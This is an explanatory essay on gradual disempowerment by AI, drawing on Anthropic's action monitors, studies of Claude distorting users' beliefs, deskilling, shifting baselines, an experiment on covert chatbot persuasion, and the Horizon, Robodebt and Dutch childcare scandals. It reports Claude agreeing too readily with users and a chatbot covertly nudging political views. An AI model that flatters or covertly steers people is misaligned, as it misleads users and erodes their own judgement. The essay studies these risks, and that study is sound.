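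Anthropic has also delegated much of the supervision. An automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. It covered more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and, according to IT之家, blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. Another monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer.

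These numbers come closer to measuring control than any count of tasks does. The blocked actions show that the company can stop an agent while it is working. The small number of human reviews is harder to interpret, because it could mean that serious problems are rare or that the monitors miss them. Neither number shows whether Anthropic could go back to doing research without Claude, or how far it would fall behind competitors if it tried.

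### Jobs and labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the best-measured indicator on Kulveit and colleagues' list. In US businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. This measure is narrower than the one behind Kulveit and colleagues' figure of 60%.

The fall in labour's share of income since 2000 looks like the decline that "Gradual Disempowerment" warns of, but most of it came before companies had capable AI. Economists have proposed several other causes, including foreign competition and the growing market power of large firms. A further fall would therefore not prove that AI was responsible. Healthy wages would not be very reassuring either, since in Korinek and Suh's model wages can keep rising until automation is far advanced. Labour's share also doesn't measure who makes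 decisions, since managers could earn the same salaries while approving whatever an AI system recommends.

Changes in hiring may give an earlier sign. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic itself has hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its number of agents has grown. Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more than technical expertise.

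People usually acquire judgement through years of junior work. If a profession halved its intake of trainees this year, its supply of people with ten years' experience would look normal until the mid-2030s. Employers would then have too few experts to check the AI or replace it, and training more would take another decade. The interviews are consistent with the shortage of skilled people that Kulveit and colleagues expect. However, the interviews cover customers of one AI company, and firms also cut hiring when interest rates rise or sales are disappointing.

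### Media and government

AI already produces a large part of what people publish. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and found that AI had written about half of the newest ones. The music streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that 50,000 of the new tracks it received each day, or 34%, were fully AI-generated.

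However, people heard very little of that music. The AI tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening on Deezer, and the company judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by software to collect royalties. Graphite similarly found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to ask about widely consumed material, since AI's share of new music uploads, about a third, is far larger than its share of listening.

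Neither count includes work that people produce with AI's help. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates from changes in word use that by late 2024 AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether an official approved every word of a UN release or hardly read it.

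The evidence from government is mainly individual cases. Members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to an analysis of parliamentary records. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted AI for a second opinion. The United Arab Emirates announced plans that year to use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments to existing ones. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and a role in public procurement, though the prime minister remained responsible for the system.

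These cases show that ministers and legislators have begun to use AI in their work, but not that anyone has lost the power to ignore it. Kristersson can disregard the second opinion he gets from AI. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings within weeks of issuing them, after lawyers pointed out serious errors. The judges later explained that their staff had used AI in drafting the rulings. It would be more worrying if the errors had been subtle, or if both the lawyers and the judges had relied on the same AI system to look for them.

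No government publishes regular figures on how often officials reject AI's advice. Such figures would be more informative than a list of places where officials use AI. But a low rejection rate could just mean that the advice was good, so researchers would also have to plant some bad advice and see how often officials caught it.

### When people let AI judge for them

Private conversations provide much more data on whether people defer to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote Kulveit's paper.

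They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project in a forest. AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic growth above conservation, even though she cares more about conservation. Or she might be clear about her position but send the council an AI-drafted letter that misstates it.

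A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortions. A small AI model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as technical help. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic published the rates in a companion article.

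| What Claude may distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

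Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

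The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about her marriage.

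In most of these cases, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and then accepted the answer, rather than being pushed towards a view they had resisted. When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and it seldom invented falsehoods.

The exact rates are uncertain. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of the test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level matters. For example, moderate distortion of beliefs is more than five times as common as severe distortion, so if a tenth of the cases rated moderate were really severe, the number of severe cases would rise by about half.

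### Why the trend and the ratings matter

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase.

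The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took place over several months. People may also have grown more comfortable discussing personal troubles with Claude. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so users sent fewer complaints about those and personal conversations made up more of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and fell towards the end of the period, so this is weak evidence for a lasting trend.

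Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more approval than the average conversation. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement. But it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. Users who have been misled may therefore not complain, as those who regret a message can, and may even recommend the product to their friends.

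This may create a commercial incentive, because developers train their models partly on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a "preference model", which developers use in training to score possible answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model's scores to select among them. Answers that took over the user's judgement became neither much more nor much less common. Training of this kind might therefore neither worsen nor reduce the problem much, unless developers specifically reward answers that return the decision to the user.

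### Why this is not yet gradual disempowerment

Situational disempowerment concerns how well people understand their situation and act on their values within it, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns how much the situation lets them do. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner who sees his position clearly and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, even though he cannot leave his cell. Likewise, a citizen might form her own opinion of a tax law without help from AI, vote accordingly, and find that no government has the power to change the law.

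The rates in the study therefore cannot show how close a society is to losing control. Companies and governments could stop needing people even if Claude never distorted anyone's judgement. People might also keep their jobs, votes and property, despite making poor decisions, if Claude distorted their judgement far more often than the study found. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

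The findings of Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection to gradual disempowerment. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members have stopped checking whether the results reflect what they value, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while people still hold the jobs. A press office might beat its rivals by publishing AI drafts within seconds, though its staff would have written something different given an hour to think. Sharma and colleagues have no data on such teams. Software development, the most common work in their sample, also had one of the lowest rates of distortion.

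Researchers outside Anthropic would struggle to look for this link. They can use analyses that AI developers publish, but the developers often choose the questions. They can also use public collections of conversations, but these lean towards casual use. Anthropic acknowledges that neither source is good enough. In the spring of 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude's usage data. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, which would help them check its figures on oversight.

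### Whether people can take a function back

Control over a delegated task depends partly on whether someone can still do it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

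In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a fall of about a fifth. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also a lower rate than before they introduced AI. If the AI works as intended, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier, and either could explain part of the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out every such difference.

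Even if AI caused the whole decline, these doctors had not lost control of their work. They could switch the AI off, and without it they still found most of what they had found before. The study did not test whether their skill would have returned after a few months of unaided practice, so the Polish data don't support the assumption in Sahoo's model of disempowerment that lost capacity never returns. But the data do suggest that people who take work back from AI could do it less well from the first day than they did before, and that this loss of skill could appear within months of delegating the work.

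Workers may not notice such a decline in themselves. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. The company found rising productivity alongside concern about fading skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Anthropic reported that employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The roughly 9,700 Claude users surveyed for the June 2026 report were more positive. Of these, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated the most reported learning as much as everyone else.

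The survey drew heavily on programmers and managers who use Claude regularly, and it relied on their own assessment. Anthropic concedes that the answers do not rule out that skills are eroding. The Polish study measured performance without AI, which is a much better test, because a programmer might sincerely report that she is learning a lot and still be unable to find a serious fault in her agent's code.

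People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigators who can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. These navigators still choose where to go and can usually tell if they have arrived. The most important skills for human control are those people need to notice when an AI system is wrong, or to keep an essential service running without it. Officials lose little if they forget how to format a benefits letter, but if they can no longer tell whether a claimant deserves the benefit, they could not correct the system even if they had the legal power to do so.

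Kulveit and colleagues' indicators mostly measure what AI does and would miss this difference. A benefits office could test for it directly by having staff decide a random sample of claims without AI each month and recording the time, cost and errors. If these rose, the office would have some warning that it was losing the ability to return to working without AI, even if the AI was performing better than ever.

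## Experiments on whether people notice slow change

A monthly test of this kind would help only if someone noticed that the results were getting slightly worse each year. The usual image for failing to notice slow change is a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils to death. Kasirzadeh describes accumulative risk as a "boiling frog scenario", although her version ends in a sudden collapse. The image suits gradual disempowerment better because it involves no sudden event.

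Real frogs tend to jump out when they are heated gradually. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated a frog in water over about ten minutes, and it tried to escape at 25°C. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water. Carl Fratscher heated the water much more slowly in 1875 and reported frogs that stayed until they stopped breathing, but modern biologists reject the story. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho warmed bullfrogs in a dry container for *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (2020). All 15 healthy frogs left it, at an average body temperature of about 36°C. The speed of heating made no difference, though even the slowest heating was faster than Fratscher's. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died.

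A healthy frog escapes slowly heated water because it senses how hot the water is, whatever the temperature was a minute earlier. People can't directly sense how much influence they have over their government or economy, so they have to compare the present with something else, such as their memories or official figures. If their idea of what is normal changes as fast as their influence shrinks, they may never notice a loss.

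People's behaviour can also depend on how fast a change happens. In an experiment reported in *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, Offerman and van der Veen (2015) subsidised people for contributing to something that benefited their whole group. Raising the subsidy to a high level had a strong effect when done quickly but only a modest one when done gradually. This is a fairly direct human version of the frog story, but the participants were responding to a reward in a game, and people may be more alert to a threat.

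### When the thing people judge becomes more common

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues studied how people's standards shift as they judge one case after another. In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots for half a second each and said whether each one was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The first group's judgements stayed the same.

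The other six experiments changed the conditions or the thing that students judged.

| What the researchers did | Students | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warned students that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | The shift remained |
| Asked some students to stay consistent, and offered some of those a prize for it | 91 | The shift remained in every group that saw fewer blue dots |
| Made blue dots rarer abruptly for some students | 37 | The shift was about as large as with a gradual change |
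| Made blue dots more common | 22 | Students called fewer dots blue |
| Made threatening faces rarer | 48 | Students saw more of the remaining faces as threats |
| Made unethical research proposals rarer | 84 | Students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

Levari and colleagues report the sizes of these shifts as curves and statistical model coefficients, which do not convert simply into a percentage of answers. By those coefficients, compared with students given no special instructions, students who could win a prize shifted about 30% less, and students who were only asked to be consistent shifted about 27% more. The prize was only $10 for each of the five most consistent people, so a larger reward might have worked better. In the dot experiments, the shift mainly affected dots in the middle of the range.

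The best-known lesson from this work is that when a problem becomes rarer, people widen their definition of it and may think they have made no progress. Under gradual disempowerment, decisions that people cannot overrule would instead become more common. In the experiment that matches this case, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%. The students' concept of blue shrank, so they stopped counting borderline dots as blue.

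Suppose a parliamentary committee reviews decisions by AI systems and counts those that officials can no longer overturn. In the first year, it reviews a decision that an official could overturn only after six months and with a court order, and counts it as a loss of control. Twenty years later, officials have no way to overturn half of all such decisions. The committee might now record an identical case as one where officials are still in charge, so its count would understate how much had changed.

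The evidence for this direction is limited because it comes from 22 students looking at dots. Levari and colleagues did not test what happens when threatening faces or unethical proposals become more common. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports a related study in which an excess of thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women.

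The effect also seems to depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a picture for targets usually miss a higher proportion of them when they are rare. If both effects carried over to politics, inspectors might overlook the first losses of control because they were rare, then excuse later borderline ones because losses had become common. This is speculative, but the usual result from visual search gives little reassurance about the early years, when a society could most easily reverse course.

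The students' standards moved just as far when blue dots became rare all at once as when they became rare gradually, so slowness did not cause the shift. This result fits poorly with the frog story. A slow loss of control may still be harder to notice than a takeover, but it would have to be for another reason, such as the lack of any striking event to report.

### How quickly people stop remarking on change

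In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem among experts. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline from there. Researchers call this a shifting baseline. A stock could shrink for a century while each generation recorded only a moderate loss.

The baseline can move much faster than that. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the weekly number of posts about the weather in counties with different temperature histories. People posted more when a cold week was unusually cold for the place and season, but not if their county had had such cold for more than five years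 in a row. What people treated as normal seemed to depend on the weather two to eight years earlier, and especially two to four years earlier.

The weather apparently still made people feel worse after they had stopped commenting on it. The researchers also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. These posts were gloomier in unusually cold weeks and in hot and humid ones, even after five to ten years of such weather.

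This study is observational, so places that had warmed or cooled could have differed in other ways, even though Moore and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between counties, for seasons and for national trends. Twitter users are not typical of the population. The results for hot weather were less certain, and became weaker when the researchers included drier places.

A baseline of this kind would hide most of a slow loss of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials can overturn every government decision in year 0, and that the share they can overturn falls by one percentage point a year. By year 40 it has fallen by 40 points, but someone who compares each year with the average of two to eight years earlier would see a loss of only 5 points, the same as in year 10. Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation for the climate. Under very high emissions, the United States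 becomes far hotter during this century than it was between 1981 and 2010. Against the shifting baseline, however, the average year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected.

However, people can know about a change without remarking on it. Climate change became a major political issue while Twitter users were getting used to the weather, largely because scientists kept comparing temperatures with a fixed period. Moore and colleagues also caution that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires as easily.

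### The same trend as a curve or as yes-or-no data

How a record is presented also affects how large a change seems. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compares two ways of showing a warming trend. The researchers describe the experiment in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. They told participants about a fictional town with warming winters and showed some of them a graph of the average winter temperature, and others whether the local lake had frozen each year. They matched the two sets of data so that the trend was equally strong in both.

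People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperatures did. Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who saw the lake data rated the impact higher than roughly two thirds of those who saw the temperatures. People who saw the lake data also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. The researchers found similar results with real data.

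A further experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely about the year it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual.

Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are like the temperature graph, since the human share of output or decisions can fall gradually for decades. A government could also publish answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether officials ran the benefits system without AI for a day that year, or whether a minister rejected the AI's budget and got another one passed. A change from years of "yes" to years of "no" might alarm people more than a slow fall in an index.

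This might lead people to fix on a turning point that never happened and blame whoever was in office that year. The answer could also change too late. If the country had lost any realistic way back in year 20, but the benefits office could still work for a day without AI in year 24, the record would falsely reassure people for four years. The experiments measured what people thought of a chart that showed many years at once, whereas people who live through a slow change see one year at a time. The researchers have also yet to test whether seeing a larger change makes anyone act.

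### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People might also fail to object to a slow loss because AI has changed what they want. A chatbot could push its users towards an opinion so gently, over many conversations, that they mistake it for their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

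The researchers built a chatbot service with most of the features of commercial ones and paid people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm opinions about it, which should have made persuasion easy.

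| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale of opinion | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

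The shift of 1 percentage point is consistent with no effect. On the five-point scale, which combines three questions and is more sensitive, the covert effect barely reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the group, so the researchers put an economics news story and suggestions for economic topics on everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. The shortage of opportunities does not fully explain the result, though. Among the people the chatbot reached, the estimated effect was less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those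 with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Capturing a culture through covert persuasion would require nudges that people don't notice and that add up over time. Velez and colleagues found little sign of either. The covert group were somewhat more likely than people who had an ordinary chatbot to call theirs biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would change more minds but would also be easier to catch, both by its users and by outsiders who regularly ask its chatbot the same questions.

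Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. If a shift of 1 point every eight weeks never faded, it would reach about 6.5 points in a year and more than 30 in five years. If each nudge wore off before the next, the shift would stay at about 1 point for as long as the chatbot kept nudging. There are hints that the effect fades. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to nudge them within a day of the final survey, 0.06 among those whose conversations had done so within a week, and 0.03 overall. This comparison may mislead, because the groups depended on what people chose to talk about. In a separate test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

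An eight-week study cannot show what would happen over years, or to children who formed their first political opinions with a chatbot's help. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive.

The experiment also involved one service among many. Users who disliked its bias could switch to another, which is why bias loses a company customers. If all the leading chatbots had the same bias, users would have no better alternative, and might not recognise the bias because they had nothing to compare it with. The experiment could not have detected a shared bias because the comparison groups also used AI, so any influence that ordinary chatbots have on everyone would have cancelled out.

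The result is therefore good evidence against one way humanity could lose control of culture, in which a company secretly steers its users towards a chosen policy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on this happening, since they worry mainly about ideas that spread without anyone intending it.

Open persuasion might matter more in the long run, but it requires people to discuss the subject with AI, and few do now. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and only about 1 in 10,000 conversations included a request for a voting recommendation. Some people already ask AI to settle personal disputes. If people came to ask it how to vote as routinely as they ask it for directions, its influence could be large without being hidden. They would know they were relying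 on AI and might see nothing wrong with it.

### From individuals to institutions

All of these studies measure individuals over fairly short periods. Levari and colleagues' students judged dots in a single session, and Velez and colleagues' participants used a chatbot for three months. Moore and colleagues could look back over 15 years of temperatures, but the posts they studied covered less than three years. A slow loss of control might take decades, and whether a society responded would depend on its parliaments, courts, statistics offices and newspapers.

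Because institutions keep records, they can notice changes that individuals miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can compare labour's share of income with its 1947 level, even if none of its staff remembers that year. Not everyone has to notice, either. If each of 10,000 officials had a 1% chance of spotting that a ministry could no longer work without its AI systems, about 100 would probably spot it.

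But institutions also replace their staff. A new official learns the job as it is now and may never hear that people once did it differently, much as young fisheries scientists accepted the stocks they found as normal. An agency may stop collecting a figure that seems out of date, or let AI systems decide which figures are worth collecting. And the 100 officials who saw the problem would still have to convince the other 9,900, who saw no change in the ministry from the year before.

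## Cases in which slow harm was recognised late

Institutions have often had warnings of slow harm and failed to act on them for years. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call this a creeping crisis, which they define as a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that develops over time, appears in smaller incidents, attracts varying attention, and gets too little response from the authorities.

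In a creeping crisis, danger can grow for years while attention comes and goes, whereas in a sudden crisis such as an earthquake the two rise together. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about violent drug gangs, but politicians did not make organised crime a priority until an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his home in 2019.

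Boin and colleagues give several reasons why attention to a problem can fade before anyone solves it. Voters, journalists and politicians can follow only a few problems at once, and they soon get bored. A government that deals with one visible incident relieves the pressure to deal with the cause. Officials may keep quiet because admitting to a problem means admitting that they neglected it. A society may also know about a threat and decide to live with it because too many people depend on whatever produces it, as with cheap antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. This last reason would apply strongly to gradual disempowerment, in which people would depend on the AI systems that were displacing them.

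Most of these examples are crises that eventually erupted. Boin and colleagues do not count the slow problems that officials fixed quietly or that went away, so their paper cannot show how often societies miss a creeping crisis. But official inquiries into three scandals where public bodies relied on automated systems to judge people show in detail what happened in the years between warning and response.

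### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began to install an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Independent operators known as subpostmasters run most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable for money that Horizon showed as missing. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that bugs could make the system show losses that had never happened. Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had to use Horizon.

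The Post Office insisted that the data was always accurate. From 2000 until autumn 2013, it used the data to prosecute people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The inquiry's chair, a retired judge, has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting, which would probably spare them the immediate prison sentence that a theft conviction would bring. When a defendant pleaded guilty, no court tested the software in that case.

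Many subpostmasters have said that Post Office staff told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In 2009 some of them formed a campaign group, and by 2016 about 555 people were ready to sue together. In 2019 a High Court judge fully accepted their main arguments. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025, and families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal.

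The judgments came about 20 years after the first warnings, but most of the public took little notice until a television drama told the story in January 2024. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes "public fervour" after the broadcast. A few months later, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) still reported delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions that another government department had brought.

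### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began to automate its search for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme, now known as Robodebt, compared the yearly income in a person's tax records with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

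Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and claims benefits, then works for the other half and earns A$26,000. A year has 26 fortnights, so the software would record an income of A$1,000 in each of them, including the 13 in which she had truthfully declared no income. The department would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

A royal commission later investigated the Robodebt scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview. Officials previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

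Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared.

By December 2016 the press had run many stories about people who had received demands for money they did not owe. Australia's main federation of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced errors. The department paused the system in January 2017 and repaired some of its technical faults, but kept averaging. This is an example of how treating a symptom can relieve the pressure to treat the cause.

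The national ombudsman then investigated. In April 2017, after a good deal of input from the department he was investigating, he reported that the system followed the law. For the next two years, ministers cited his report to answer critics. The anti-corruption commission found that a second official had intentionally misled him.

Some people also appealed to a tribunal and won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* dates the first Robodebt ruling by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, to March 2017. The department complied with such rulings in the individual cases but otherwise ignored them. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few other people learnt of them.

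The government conceded in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

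Most of this harm came after the problem became public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about 81% followed the outcry. The government that published these figures had just replaced the one responsible, but the figures come from evidence given to the royal commission.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

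Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the tax office. From 2013, the office used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims staff should check. Staff often treated small mistakes as fraud. They ordered parents to repay tens of thousands of euros (DutchNews, *Renske Leijten*, 2020) and refused them debt relief. This scandal is weaker evidence about automation than the other two because the model only helped select claims, while officials made the accusations and a harsh reading of the law determined the size of the debts.

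In March 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office advised her superiors that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but they set her memo aside. That August, the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families who had lost their allowance in 2014. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking questions, and from 2018 journalists uncovered more cases. The Associated Press article *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020) notes that one minister had already quit over the scandal in 2019.

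A Dutch parliamentary committee published its findings on the child benefits scandal in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented injustice*, and the whole government resigned the next month. By then, according to DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021), officials had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and some had lost their jobs, marriages or homes. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the authorities removed hundreds of children from their families as a result.

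Parents could go to court throughout, but for years this did not expose the harm. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court, though independent, accepted the rule that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance.

### Where the years went

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 1999 | 2015 | 2013 |
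| First credible warning | 1999, from Fujitsu staff | Late 2014, from government lawyers | March 2017, from a tax office lawyer |
| First public warning | About 2000, from subpostmasters | December 2016, from the press and charities | August 2017, from the national ombudsman |
| Official recognition | 2019, by the High Court | November 2019, by the government | December 2020, by a parliamentary committee |
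| Trigger | A lawsuit by about 555 people | Two Federal Court cases | Press reports and questions in parliament |
| People harmed | About 10,000 eligible for compensation, of whom many had convictions | 381,000 refunded, and over 500,000 by the government's count | At least 10,000 by early 2021 |
| Who could object | Subpostmasters in court, and members of parliament | Benefit recipients before a tribunal or court, and the ombudsman | Parents in court, the ombudsman and members of parliament |
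| Delay from first credible warning | About 20 years | About 5 years | Nearly 4 years |
| Delay from first public warning | About 19 years | Nearly 3 years | Over 3 years |

The length of each delay depends on which dates are used. If the Horizon complaints became credible only when the campaign group formed in 2009, the Horizon delay falls to ten years. If the first Dutch families to protest in 2014 count as a credible warning, the Dutch delay rises to more than six years.

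Whichever of these dates is used, almost all of the delay came after people had noticed the problem. A subpostmaster who had counted the cash knew that same evening that something was wrong. The delay lasted years because the people who knew could not make anyone with authority act, and the organisations with authority had reasons to protect their systems. Experiments on individual perception therefore cover only the early part of the problem.

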